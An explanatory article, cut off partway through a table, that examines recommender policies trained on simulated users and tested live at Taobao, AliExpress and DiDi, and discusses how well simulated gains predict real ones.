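# Recommender policies trained on simulated users and tested in live experiments

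## What it means for a simulated gain to hold up

A recommender system is software that decides which products, videos, songs or search results a person sees on a platform. Some companies now test new rules for making that choice on simulated users before trying them on real ones. Engineers at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, the ride-hailing company DiDi, Spotify and YouTube have all published work that followed this order. They usually claim that the new rule worked in simulation and then worked live. That claim can mean several different things, some of them much weaker than it suggests.

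### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

Researchers call the rule a policy. It takes in what the system knows about a user at a given moment (the state) and returns something to show (the action). The user's response produces a number, the reward, which represents whatever the company wants more of. *Accelerating Offline Reinforcement Learning Application in Real-Time Bidding and Recommendation* (Kiyohara, Kawakami and Saito, 2021) gives about the simplest version, in which the state is a set of facts about the user, the action is one recommended item, and the reward records whether the user clicks. Real systems are more complicated. On YouTube's homepage, an action is a list of videos, and the reward has to capture how much the user engages with the one they pick.

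Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error. The program takes an action, observes the reward and the new state, and adjusts the policy so that actions with good consequences become more likely. What sets the approach apart, as Afsar, Crump and Far (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems*, explain in their survey of the field, is that an action affects later rewards as well as the next one. The program therefore tries to maximise a sum over time, usually written as

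V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where π is the policy, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E means the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum that follows a given recommendation is its long-term value. A myopic policy ignores everything after the first term.

In an invented example, users click video A half the time and then leave for good. They click video B only 40% of the time, but they always come back for one more visit, with another 40% chance of a click. A myopic policy shows A. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, A is worth 0.5 clicks and B is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76, so a policy that maximises long-term value shows B.

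Platforms hold enormous logs of past behaviour, but these are a limited guide to how a new policy would perform because they record how people responded to the policy running at the time, known as the behaviour policy. If that policy hardly ever showed video B, the logs contain little about what happens when someone is shown it. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) say in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* that companies rarely deploy a new policy without first testing it on real people, because it changes what users see and therefore how they behave.

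### Simulated users and live tests

Reinforcement learning needs a great many trials, and most of the early ones are bad. Running them on real customers costs money, takes days to months, and gives the customers a poor experience, according to *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018). The damage can also be permanent. Hsu and colleagues worked on the screens that ask new YouTube Music users which artists they like. Each user goes through those screens once, so someone who gets a bad experimental version can't be shown a better one later. Researchers outside the large companies don't even have a large user base to experiment on, as *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) mentions in passing.

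A user simulator is a program that stands in for real users. It must generate users with a realistic mix of tastes and circumstances, as well as their responses to what the policy shows them. The policy shows something, the simulator returns a click, a purchase, a skip or an exit, and the state changes. This loop can repeat as many times as the computing budget allows, without bad recommendations driving away real customers.

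Simulated responses depend on the quality of the model that generates them, so they can differ from real users' responses to the same policy. This difference is called the reality gap. Kiyohara and colleagues argue that some gap is unavoidable because the designer has to approximate the unknown probabilities of each response and each change of state. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, who built a simulator themselves, state in *SARDINE* (2024) that good results in a simulator do not guarantee success in a live system. The gap tends to matter most in testing new policies, where a simulator would be most useful. A model fitted to logs learns how users respond to the behaviour policy, but a new policy may lead to situations that the logs barely cover. Counterfactual robustness is a simulator's ability to predict responses to policies that did not produce its training data.

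In a live test, or A/B test, the company assigns real users at random to the new policy or an existing one and compares the results. Because assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the policy. This difference, on whatever metric the company has chosen, is the policy effect. Hsu and colleagues call well-designed A/B tests the "gold standard", which seems right for measuring this effect. But a live test gives only the average effect on one metric, for the users who took part, over the days it ran, relative to one particular policy. The effect changes if the comparison policy does. A win also doesn't show why the policy won, or whether the simulator contributed.

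### What the simulator was for

A project can use a simulator in three ways, and a reader who skims the abstract can easily confuse them.

The most direct use of simulated users is to train a policy. Shi and colleagues trained a search policy on the simulated shoppers of Virtual Taobao and then deployed it on Taobao. If such a policy outperforms its baseline with real customers, then what it learned from the simulated ones carried over at least well enough to produce that gain.

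Researchers may instead use a simulator to test a learning method, then apply the method to real logs. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared versions of its method, SlateQ, on simulated users, but trained the policy that went live on YouTube from logged data. That policy's success is evidence for the method. It leaves open whether the simulated users resembled YouTube's viewers at all, though they may not have needed to for testing a method.

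A simulator can also be used to measure finished policies. The team runs several of them against simulated users and sends the promising ones on to a live test, as Hsu and colleagues did at YouTube Music. This use depends on accurate forecasts, and some errors are harder to catch than others. Hsu and colleagues point out that the live test will expose a policy the simulator overrated, at some expense. But the team may drop a good policy that the simulator underrated and never discover the mistake.

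Only training in the simulator involves transferring the policy itself, and it also demands the most of the simulator. When a team chooses among a few candidates, the simulator's errors have only a few chances to mislead it. A learning algorithm searches a vast number of possible policies for the one with the highest simulated score. If a quirk of the simulator raises that score more than pleasing real users would, the search is likely to find it. This is called simulator exploitation, where a policy scores well because of the simulator's errors rather than anything real users respond to.

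### How closely the two results agree

The minimum standard is that the simulated and live effects have the same sign, so that a policy that helped in simulation also helps live. This may be all a company needs to decide whether to launch. But it is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, since a coin toss gets the sign right half the time. It is even weaker if the team only tests policies it already has good reason to expect will work, because when most policies succeed live, a simulator that predicts a gain for every one will usually be right.

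With several policies, one can check whether simulation ranks them in the same order as live experiments. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) did this with 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform. They ran the competing strategies on simulated users and computed the Spearman correlation between simulated and real outcomes. This correlation compares rankings, and is 1 if the two orders match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The order is what matters for picking a winner, and with many policies it is hard to get right by luck (with only three, a random order is right one time in six). But the correlation doesn't measure the size of effects, so a simulator that triples every effect still scores 1.

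A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get the sign of an effect wrong. If it predicts gains of 3%, 2% and 1% for three policies and the live effects are +1%, 0% and −1%, the ranking is perfect but the third policy does harm.

The most demanding standard is agreement in size. A company needs it whenever it has to weigh a gain against something else, such as extra computing costs or a loss on another metric. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *UserArena*, a benchmark for simulated shoppers, measure it with an effect ratio:

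effect ratio = simulated policy effect ÷ live policy effect

The ratio of the simulated effect to the live effect is 1 when the prediction is perfect. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the simulator understated the effect, a ratio above 1 means it overstated it, and a negative ratio means it got the direction wrong. If a new policy raises clicks by 3% in simulation and by 1% live, the ratio is 3. For a single pair of ranking policies, Zhao and colleagues found ratios from 0.004 to 2.154 across eight simulators, so the choice of simulator can change the prediction from almost no effect to about double the real one.

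The ratio has an awkward property, which is that it divides by the live effect, and live effects in this field are often close to zero. Keep the simulated gain at 3% and let the live result shrink:

| Live effect | Effect ratio | Simulated minus live |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0% | 3 | 2.0 points |
| +0.5% | 6 | 2.5 points |
| +0.1% | 30 | 2.9 points |
| −0.1% | −30 | 3.1 points |

The last two live results are practically the same and could easily come from two runs of one experiment. Yet the ratio of the simulated effect to the live effect changes from 30 to −30 between them, while the difference between the two effects barely changes.

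Uncertainty in the live result makes this worse. Suppose the live test gives +0.1% with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.7% to +0.9%. If the simulated 3% is treated as exact, every ratio above about 3.3 or below about −4.3 fits the data. The test shows that the simulator overshot, because 3% lies well outside the interval, but it does not show by what factor. For one change at YouTube Music, the figures in Hsu and colleagues imply a ratio of about −1.8 using the live test result and about 1.2 using the result measured after launch. An effect ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the live effect and its interval, and Zhao and colleagues report neither.

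The ratio of simulated to real gains also depends on whether the gains are measured in relative terms or in percentage points. Suppose simulated users click on 10% of items under the old policy and 10.3% under the new one, while real users go from 5% to 5.05%. The relative gains are 3% and 1%, a ratio of 3. In percentage points, the gains are 0.3 and 0.05, a ratio of 6. Zhao and colleagues use the difference in rates, while many company papers report relative changes. Both measures are valid, but a ratio based on one can't be compared with a ratio based on the other.

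### Five questions for any case

Most published cases do not supply everything that a full comparison would need. Five questions bring out what is there and what is missing.

1. Did the company train the deployed policy in the simulator? If it trained the policy on logs, or only used the simulator to pick a finalist, a live win may still be impressive, but no policy has transferred from simulated users to real ones.

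2. Did anyone publish a prediction for the same metric and the same comparison policy? A simulated gain in purchases cannot forecast a live gain in viewing time, and a gain over a weak opponent cannot forecast one over a strong opponent. Shi and colleagues, for instance, report simulated gains over a random policy and live gains over policies trained by supervised learning, so dividing one by the other would produce a meaningless number. Timing matters as well. A forecast from before the live test is worth more than one from a simulator whose builders already knew the answer.

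3. How uncertain are both numbers? Live tests suffer from sampling noise, and the remedy is more users or more time. Simulated results have sampling noise too, which a team can shrink almost for free by running more simulated users. Hsu and colleagues warn that this does nothing about the other source of error, namely that the model of the users may be wrong. A very narrow interval around a simulated effect shows that the team ran the simulator many times.

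4. How long did the live test run? Ie and colleagues ran theirs for three weeks. That is long enough to find out whether people spend more time watching during those weeks, and too short to find out whether they are still around a year later. The question is most pressing for policies that somebody trained to maximise long-term value, because the rewards that are supposed to justify them may arrive after the test has ended.

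5. Could the simulated users' tastes change at all? In SARDINE, the simulator that Deffayet and colleagues built, users can get bored with a topic and the items they click can alter what they like, but only if the experimenter switches those mechanisms on. Where a simulator holds tastes fixed, a policy earns nothing by changing what people want, and the simulation gives no warning if the same policy does so to real users. Such a change is called a preference shift: offered the same options as before, the person would now choose differently. An ordinary live test will not settle the matter either, since clicks can go up because the policy has found what people like or because people have come to like what the policy shows them.

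## Training a search policy on simulated shoppers at Taobao

To build the Virtual Taobao simulator, Shi and colleagues ranked search results at random for a share of Taobao's live traffic and recorded what shoppers did, which gave them about 400 million records. They fitted the simulator to those records, trained a search policy on the simulated shoppers and put that policy on the real site.

The simulator was trained on logs from a random behaviour policy, which are rarely available. Ordinary logs mostly contain rankings that somebody expected to work, while random rankings also show how people respond to odd ones. This should make the simulator more reliable for policies that rank differently from the one that produced the logs, but collecting the data means showing many shoppers poor search results. Shi and colleagues point out that their method makes no assumption about where the data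 come from and could use logs from any unknown ranking model. But they didn't try it on such logs, so their result is weak evidence for a simulator built from ordinary ones.

### How the simulator represents a search

The policy's action is a vector, a list of numbers that determines how the engine sorts the products that match a request. In the version of the simulator that the group later released, the numbers are weights on 27 product attributes, such as price and sales volume. The engine multiplies each product's attributes by the weights, adds up the results and shows the ten products with the highest totals. For instance, a large weight on sales volume moves bestsellers to the top.

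The engine's state consists of the customer's features and search request. After looking at a page of results, the customer buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. The engine receives a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. Its state stays the same if the customer turns the page, but if the customer buys or leaves, the simulator draws a new customer with a new request.

The simulated customer is also a policy. It takes the customer's features, the engine's action and the page number as inputs, and outputs one of the three responses. Shi and colleagues assume that shoppers remember the last few pages they looked at, but the inputs include only the number of earlier pages, not their contents. The inputs also leave out the products, so the simulated customer responds to the weights used to sort the page rather than to the products on it.

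This design limits long-term effects, because a page can affect later sales only by keeping the customer browsing. In an invented example, 10% of customers buy on any given page under policy A, 50% turn to the next one and 40% leave. Under policy B, 9% buy, 60% turn the page and 31% leave. With no limit on the number of pages, the chance that a customer buys before leaving is 0.10 / (1 − 0.50) = 20% under A and 0.09 / (1 − 0.60) = 22.5% under B. Policy B sells more per customer even though a customer is more likely to buy on any given page under A, and a reinforcement learning method can discover that. But the simulator draws new customers independently of past recommendations, so a policy isn't rewarded for bringing people back next week or penalized for annoying them. The simulator also doesn't let recommendations change customers' tastes.

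### Generating the customers

The program needs customers with plausible features and requests before it can simulate a response. Shi and colleagues started from generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and the discriminator scores how real a record looks. Training alternates between improving the discriminator at spotting artificial records and improving the generator at producing records that pass as real.

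An ordinary GAN, they found, tends to produce the most common kinds of customer over and over. That would be a serious flaw here, since a policy trained only on typical shoppers would get no practice with the others. Their variant, GAN-SD (GAN for Simulating Distributions), trains the generator to maximise

D(G(z)) + α H(V(G(z))) − β KL(V(G(z)) ‖ V(x))

where z is the random input, G(z) is a generated customer, x is a real one, D is the discriminator's score and V is the type of customer. H stands for entropy, which measures how evenly the generated customers spread over the types and is highest when every type is equally common. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the generated mix of types matches the real mix and grows as they move apart. Shi and colleagues set both α and β to 1.

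The entropy and divergence terms favour different mixes of customers. Suppose 90% of real customers are of one type and 10% of another. The divergence term favours a 90/10 mix and the entropy term favours 50/50. With equal weights, the best compromise makes each type's share proportional to the square root of its real share, which gives 75/25. The discriminator's score should pull the mix back towards the real one, but the formula still favours too many rare customers.

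Judging by the group's checks, the skew did little harm. They generated a million customers and found proportions similar to those of Taobao's real customers on three features: search category (eight values), purchasing power (three levels) and whether the customer was marked "high level". But they compared one feature at a time, so they would have missed wrong combinations, such as the right number of big spenders searching in the wrong categories.

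### Imitating the shoppers and the search engine together

The simplest way to imitate a shopper is behaviour cloning, which treats each logged decision to buy, turn the page or leave as a separate example to copy, given the customer and the page. Errors build up over a simulated session because one unrealistic response leads to a situation that is rarer in the data, where the next response is more likely to be wrong too.

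Generative adversarial imitation learning, an existing technique, deals with this by letting the imitator run and judging the behaviour that results. A discriminator compares simulated behaviour with real behaviour, and a reinforcement learning algorithm rewards the imitator for being hard to tell apart from the real thing. Shi and colleagues extended the technique to two imitators at once and named the result MAIL, for multi-agent adversarial imitation learning. Their reason was that the logged customers had been responding to one fixed platform policy, and a new policy changes the customers' surroundings. MAIL therefore learns an imitation of the search engine alongside the imitation of the customers. Each round of training has four steps:

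1. GAN-SD supplies a customer with a request.
2. The imitation engine chooses an action and the imitation customer buys, turns the page or leaves. This continues until the session ends, and then the next customer arrives.
3. The discriminator learns to separate these simulated sessions from real ones.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts both imitations together so that the discriminator finds their sessions harder to spot. The algorithm is trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far a policy can move in a single update.

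Finally, the researchers keep the imitation customers and use them to train a new engine policy.

Shi and colleagues argue that customers learned in this way will respond realistically to engines other than the one in the logs. Some of their checks provide little evidence for this. In one, they split a day's data into twelve parts, fitted a separate simulator to each, and found that the simulated purchase rate rose and fell over the day much as the real one did. But those simulators used the same random policy that had produced the data, so the close match shows only that they fit the logs well. That fit is necessary, but it is harder to get realistic responses to a different engine.

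### Penalising unfamiliar actions

When the group trained new policies with TRPO, the policies exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. Virtual Taobao was most accurate for policies close to the one that produced the logs, but those policies offered little improvement.

An obvious remedy is to penalise a policy for straying from the behaviour policy. Shi and colleagues wanted a method that would work when nobody has a copy of that policy, so they looked for a substitute and noticed that most of the logged actions had a small norm. The norm of a vector is its length, usually calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their action norm constraint shrinks the reward for actions longer than a threshold μ:

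r′ = r / (1 + ρ max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

Here r is the original reward, ‖a‖ is the norm of the action and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. They used ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01. An action with a norm of 0.51 exceeds the threshold μ by 0.5, so a purchase that follows it counts for 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, instead of 1. The action has to produce 50% more purchases than one within the threshold to earn the same reward.

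The vector's length is a crude measure of unfamiliarity, because a short vector can still weigh the attributes in a combination that the logs hardly contain. Penalising length is also odd because, in the released version of the simulator, doubling every weight doubles every product's total and leaves the order unchanged, so a real shopper would see the same page. A simulated customer takes the weights as input, so it could still respond differently. If the live engine sorted products in the same way, a policy could have raised its simulated sales just by making the weights larger, and the penalty would have prevented this. Shi and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. The live engine may also have combined the weights with other scores, in which case length would affect what real shoppers saw too.

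The group trained one policy with the constraint and one without, then ran both on the real Taobao. The constrained policy consistently led to more goods sold and a higher total sales value. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, since the two policies came from the same algorithm and simulator and differed only in the constraint. It supports the diagnosis that the unconstrained policy had learned some of the simulator's mistakes.

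### Trying the policies on later data

A policy trained in a simulator built from past customers' data has to work for future customers. To test this, Shi and colleagues used MAIL to build a simulator from one day's data and trained a policy in it with the norm constraint. They then built three more simulators, from data collected a day, a week and a month later, and measured how much better the policy still performed than a random one. They repeated the procedure with behaviour cloning in place of MAIL.

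The advantage over the random policy shrank faster for the policy trained in the behaviour-cloning simulator, which did worse than random after a month.

This second test was also simulated, so it isn't decisive evidence for MAIL. No policy trained by behaviour cloning was tested on real customers. The description also implies that the MAIL policy was tested in later MAIL simulators and the behaviour-cloning policy in later behaviour-cloning ones. A bad score after a month could therefore mean that the policy no longer worked well or that the simulator was poor. Running each policy in both kinds of simulator would have helped to separate these explanations, and it would have required only more computing time.

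### The live result

The main live experiment compared the policy from Virtual Taobao with two baseline policies fitted to the same historical data by supervised learning. The first baseline used only records that ended in a purchase and learned to reproduce the engine's action in each. The second did the same, but with one extra term that pushed it away from actions that had not led to a purchase and another that kept its actions small.

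The main measure was the share of result pages on which shoppers bought something. It was 0.096 for the first baseline, 0.098 for the second and 0.101 for the policy trained on simulated shoppers, a relative gain of about 5% over the first baseline and 3% over the second. Because the rates are rounded to three decimal places, the gain over the second baseline could be anything from 2% to 4%. Revenue rose by more than 2%.

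A policy can sell more per customer and still have a lower purchase rate per page if its customers look at more pages, as with the invented policies A and B. The rate could also rise because people give up sooner. That is unlikely to explain the rise at Taobao, because the total number of goods sold also went up.

The policy's training carried over to real customers, at least in direction, since it sold more than two policies fitted directly to the same records despite being trained only on simulated customers. How much the simulator contributed is less clear. Both baselines copy actions, so some of the gain may come from using reinforcement learning instead of copying. If two quite different weightings both sell well to the same kind of customer, a copying model that minimises squared error will predict their average, which may sell badly. The paper doesn't test a reinforcement learning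 method trained directly on the logs without a simulator, which would have been a stronger baseline. It also doesn't compare the new policy with Taobao's production ranking at the time, so it doesn't show whether the policy would have improved the site.

The uncertainty is also hard to judge because the 2018 text gives neither the length of the live tests nor any confidence intervals. Shi and colleagues presented a version of the work at the AAAI conference in 2019, and its abstract describes the live performance as "significantly superior" without giving a duration or an interval. Random variation among page views is probably a minor concern. With purchase rates near 10%, a gap of 0.003 would equal three standard errors after about 180,000 page views per policy, if each view were independent, and Taobao reaches that number quickly. Variation between days is more worrying. The group could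 compare only two policies at a time, so it ran the new policy against each baseline separately, yet it reports a single rate of 0.101 for the new policy. Purchase rates on Taobao change over the day, and outsiders can't check how steady the advantage was without dates and daily figures.

### The prediction that nobody published

Virtual Taobao produced a policy but no published forecast of how well that policy would do against the supervised baselines. The paper's simulated gains are measured only against a random policy, so an effect ratio can't be calculated.

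Shi and colleagues could not forecast revenue because they modelled neither product prices nor the number of customers. The revenue gain of more than 2% therefore had no simulated result to compare it with. In training, the policy also earned the same simulated reward for a cheap purchase as for an expensive one.

For the purchase rate, however, the group could have run both supervised baselines on the simulated customers and recorded the expected gap before going live. That would have shown whether the simulator predicted a 3% improvement, or a 30% improvement of which only a tenth appeared in the live test. Both predictions might lead to the same launch, but a simulator that overestimates the improvement tenfold is a much less reliable guide to the next policy.

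### The released simulator and a later one for AliExpress

The group released a smaller version of Virtual Taobao, which is now a standard testing ground for recommendation research. Unlike the system in the paper, this version simulates clicks rather than purchases, and the group trained it on a medium-sized, anonymised dataset. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2021), who introduced *RL4RS*, a dataset from the games company NetEase, observe that the released environment is low-dimensional and pre-trained, and that its raw logs are not public. Without the logs, other researchers cannot rebuild the simulator or check it against the behaviour it is supposed to copy.

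Such a check could use data like NetEase's, but Virtual Taobao offers outsiders nothing comparable. Wang and colleagues published logs from a NetEase game from before and after the company deployed a reinforcement learning policy. The simpler of the two recommendation tasks has roughly 940,000 sessions from before deployment and 780,000 from after. Anyone can fit a model to the earlier logs and test how well it predicts behaviour under the later policy.

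*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a student project report by Yu, Gu and colleagues, complained that the simulator contains no concrete items and that a recommendation has no effect on what the user does in the next round. The first criticism is fair, and it also applies to the original design. The second is too strong if it means that recommendations have no consequences, since a bad page can make a simulated customer leave. By contrast, *Plug-and-Play Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Policy Synthesis for Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (2022), which also used the simulator, says each customer has three changeable attributes that represent interests shifting during a session. Even if that is right, the changes end with the session, because the next session begins with a newly generated customer.

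The same paper reports its Virtual Taobao scores under "online evaluation", a phrase that normally means a test on real users. *Contrastive Representation for Interactive Recommendation* (2024) calls the simulator a "real-time virtual user simulation platform" and uses it as its main test environment. The clicks are simulated in both cases. Good scores show that a method can learn in this particular simulator. The original live result does not validate them, because it tested a different policy trained on a fuller model.

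Two members of the original team, Yang Yu and Qing Da, later worked on AESim, a simulator for the search engine of AliExpress, another Alibaba shopping platform. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Imitate The World* and note that Virtual Taobao cannot evaluate a complete list of products, which AESim can do. For each simulated request, AESim retrieves 1,000 real products, a ranking model cuts them to 50, another model sets the final order, and simulated users click on or buy from the resulting list. Gao and colleagues used AESim to score ranking models rather than to train a policy by reinforcement learning, so their work doesn't repeat the Taobao experiment.

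It does provide the comparison that the Taobao work lacks. The team scored four ranking models in AESim and published ten days of live results for each. The simulated scores are relative to the simplest of the four, a "point-wise" model that rates each product separately. The live percentages are relative to an unidentified baseline, so the table below averages them over the ten days and subtracts the point-wise model's average. The resulting ratios are approximate.

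| Model | Simulated effect | Live effect | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-wise | −0.26% | −0.34 points | 0.8 |
| ListMLE | −1.00% | −2.65 points | 0.4 |
| DLCM | −17.1% | −1.65 points | 10 |

The pair-wise model learns from comparisons between two products, while ListMLE and DLCM learn from whole lists. AESim correctly predicted the direction of the change for all three. It also ranked the point-wise, pair-wise and ListMLE models in the correct order, although the gap between the top two was small and the pair-wise model came out ahead on two of the ten days. For DLCM, the simulated loss was about ten times the live one, and AESim ranked it last when ListMLE was the worst. Three conventional measures of ranking accuracy had put DLCM first, so relying on them would have led to a bigger mistake. Gao and colleagues recommend treating AESim's score as a "rough judgment".

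Their daily figures also help in judging the Taobao result. Each model served millions of users a day, yet its measured difference from the baseline varied by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points over the ten days. The pair-wise model was 1.34% above the baseline on the sixth day and 0.85% below it on the tenth. If Taobao's results varied similarly, a revenue gain of just over 2% would be doubtful after a single day but convincing after several weeks.

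## Keeping a policy from exploiting the simulator's errors

A policy's score in a simulator reflects both its real performance and the simulator's errors. Training rewards any increase in the score, so the policy can improve its score by exploiting the errors. Engineers at DiDi, AliExpress and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou have published ways to limit this, and all three companies tested the resulting policies on real traffic.

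### How training finds the errors

A simulator tends to be least accurate where it has the least logged data. In an invented example, a shop can show each visitor one of three pages. Page A accounts for 90% of logged visits and page B for the other 10%. No visitor has seen page C, so the simulator has to extrapolate from A and B. The table gives purchases per 100 visits.

| Page | Share of logs | True value | Simulated value | Simulated value after penalty |
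|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10% | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| C | 0% | 6 | 15 | 10 |

A policy trained on the simulated values shows everyone page C. The simulator predicts that page C will bring 50% more purchases than page A, but the page actually brings 40% fewer. Testing the simulator on fresh logs from the same behaviour policy would not have exposed the problem, because its error averages only 0.1 purchases per 100 logged visits.

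The opposite error would have done no harm here. If the simulator had put page C at 3, the policy would have ignored it. Training therefore steers towards actions that the simulator overrates. (Chance error has a milder effect of the same kind when a team picks the best of several candidates.)

The last column subtracts 5 from the score of any page that is missing from the logs. Page B now has the highest score, so the policy chooses it and real purchases rise by 20%. If the simulator had been right that page C was worth 15, the penalised policy would still choose B, and purchases would rise by 20% instead of 50%. The logs don't show whether the simulator is right about page C, so a method that keeps a policy close to the old one gives up real improvements as well as imaginary ones. Taobao's action norm constraint, which penalises large actions, has the same drawback.

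### Correcting the logs before building the simulator

Even large logs can be misleading because people choose what to respond to. In the Yahoo dataset used in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2020), 24.6% of voluntary ratings were the top score of 5, compared with only 2.6% of ratings for randomly selected items. A simulator fitted to the voluntary ratings will produce users who rate items too highly.

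Their remedy is to weight each rating by one divided by the probability that it would appear in the logs. Suppose 10 people would give an item a 5 and 90 would give it a 2, for a true average of 2.3. Half of the people who like it leave a rating, but only a tenth of the others do. The logs then contain five 5s and nine 2s, which average about 3.07. With the weights, each 5 counts twice and each 2 counts ten times, which restores the average of 2.3. The simulated users in this project click on any item with a predicted rating above 3, so a model with no other information about a user would predict a click from the raw ratings and a skip from the weighted ones.

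Huang and colleagues trained one policy in a simulator built from raw ratings and another in a simulator built from weighted ratings. The first policy got more clicks during training, but the second did better in most comparisons when they ran both in a third simulator, built from ratings of randomly selected items. The policies' scores in their own simulators were a poor guide to which policy was better.

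The correction does not always help. On artificial data with controlled bias, weighting helped when the bias was strong but led to fewer clicks over ten recommendations when the bias was mild. Huang and colleagues suspect that a few heavily weighted low ratings lowered the estimates. Weighting also can't help with page C, since a page that nobody has seen has no ratings to weight. The study did not include a live test, so the third simulator was the closest it came to a real audience.

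### A hidden influence on DiDi's drivers

DiDi recommends programmes that pay its drivers a bonus for completing a task. Its records leave out much of what affects a driver's day. Suppose staff offer bonuses only on concert nights, when drivers would complete 13 orders without a bonus and 14 with one. On other nights, drivers complete 10. A simulator fitted to the records, which don't include concerts, would attribute four extra orders to the bonus instead of one, and a policy trained in that simulator would probably pay too many bonuses.

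The concert is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded influence on both the platform's action and the response. Penalizing unfamiliar actions doesn't correct for it, because bonuses are familiar actions.

Shang, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation*, tried to solve this problem by extending MAIL, the method behind Virtual Taobao. Their version, DEMER, adds a third policy for the hidden influence. The imitations still train against a discriminator, as in MAIL, but each simulated step now has three parts:

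1. The platform policy chooses a programme for the driver.
2. The hidden policy takes the driver's state and the programme and produces an influence, in the same numerical format as a programme.
3. The driver policy responds to the state, the programme and the influence, and its response updates the state.

Each simulation starts from the first state in a real driver's history, and the discriminator scores the platform's choices and the drivers' responses separately.

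Nobody can observe the hidden policy's output, so the method trains the hidden and driver policies as a single joint policy, whose inputs and outputs both appear in the logs. The trained joint policy then serves as the simulated driver, and DiDi can train a new platform policy against it.

A weakness of this design is that the joint policy takes only recorded information as input, and the discriminator rewards it for reproducing the recorded responses. If it did so perfectly in the concert example, it would still predict 14 orders with a bonus and 10 without. The hidden policy can't account for tonight's concert unless the records contain some sign of it. Shang and colleagues did show, in an artificial environment, that DEMER roughly recovered a hidden influence and distorted the visible policies less than MAIL did. But that influence followed a fixed rule that depended only on recorded quantities,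 which made it much easier to recover than a concert.

On DiDi's own data, DEMER assigned a higher likelihood to new records than MAIL did. The two reproduced the trend in completed orders about equally well, with correlations of 0.79 for DEMER and 0.81 for MAIL. DEMER did better on the trend in drivers' income, with a correlation of 0.86 against MAIL's 0.79.

The live test covered three cities of different sizes. In each city, the team randomly split drivers into two equal groups. One group received programmes from the existing policy, and the other received programmes from the policy trained in DEMER's simulator.

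| City | Change in completed orders | Change in drivers' income |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10.73% | +6.16% |
| B | +10.16% | +9.38% |
| C | +18.47% | +17.84% |
| All three | +11.74% | +8.71% |

These effects are very large for a live test, and their direction is the same in all three cities. The account of the test omits its length, confidence intervals and what the programmes cost DiDi. The cost matters because larger bonuses could increase orders even if the policy did not choose programmes well. Income rose less than orders did, so drivers earned roughly 3% less per order. If the income figure includes bonuses, this makes a simple increase in bonuses a less likely explanation.

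A more serious problem is that drivers in the same city compete for passengers. Suppose a city has 1,000 orders a day and each of the test's two groups of drivers would normally complete 500. If the new programmes encourage one group to take 25 orders that the other would have served, the totals become 525 and 475. The test would show a gain of 10.5%, yet the city would have no more orders than before. Randomly assigning drivers doesn't prevent this. Assigning whole cities, or alternating the two policies over time within a city, would have given a better estimate of the effect on the business.

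The test also can't show whether the hidden policy helped, because it didn't include a policy trained in a plain MAIL simulator. Shang and colleagues came closer to publishing a forecast than the Taobao team. They ran the new policy in two simulators built from later data and charted the number of completed orders alongside the number in the real records. But they don't state the simulated gain as a percentage or compare it with the live gain.

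### One policy for fifteen simulators

A later DiDi project used DEMER as a component and assumed that every simulator it produced would be wrong somewhere. Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Sim2Rec*, trained one policy across many simulators, a technique borrowed from robotics. A robot that has practised on simulated floors with different amounts of friction can work out from its first few steps what kind of floor it is on. Sim2Rec applies the same idea to drivers:

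1. Fit 15 simulators with DEMER, using different random starting points and data from different cities.
2. Pick a simulator and a city at random, start from a logged state, and run the policy for at most five simulated days.
3. Adjust or discard the results where the simulators are likely to be wrong.
4. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and return to step 2.

A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one day to the next, takes as input the driver's history and a summary of the other drivers in the same city. It outputs a vector z that describes how the driver seems to behave, and the policy chooses a programme based on z and the driver's current state. The policy receives no label identifying the simulator. On the real platform, the same network infers z from real drivers' behaviour.

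This works only if real drivers resemble some of the simulated ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee it. The third step therefore contains several safeguards. One changes the daily reward to

r = orders − α × cost − 0.01 × U

where α converts the platform's spending into an equivalent number of orders, and U measures how far the simulators' predictions lie from their average. The policy earns less where the simulators disagree. The limit of five days gives small errors less time to build up. It also makes it harder for the policy to learn about effects that take several weeks to appear.

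Disagreement among the simulators can't reveal an error they all share, so the team added two filters. One removes drivers whose simulated response to a larger bonus is in the wrong direction in every simulator. The other ends the run if the policy chooses an action outside the range the driver has experienced in the past 14 days, and assigns a reward equivalent to the worst possible result every day from then on.

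To measure the safeguards' effect, Chen and colleagues trained the policy with and without them on 12 simulators and tested it in one of the remaining three. The figures are changes relative to the behaviour policy.

| Version | Orders in training | Orders in the test simulator | Cost in training | Cost in the test simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | +1.6% | +2.0% | +4.5% | +0.9% |
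| No protection against prediction errors | +2.3% | +1.3% | −4.0% | −8.0% |
| No filters for extrapolation errors | +8.2% | +8.1% | −11.1% | −10.0% |

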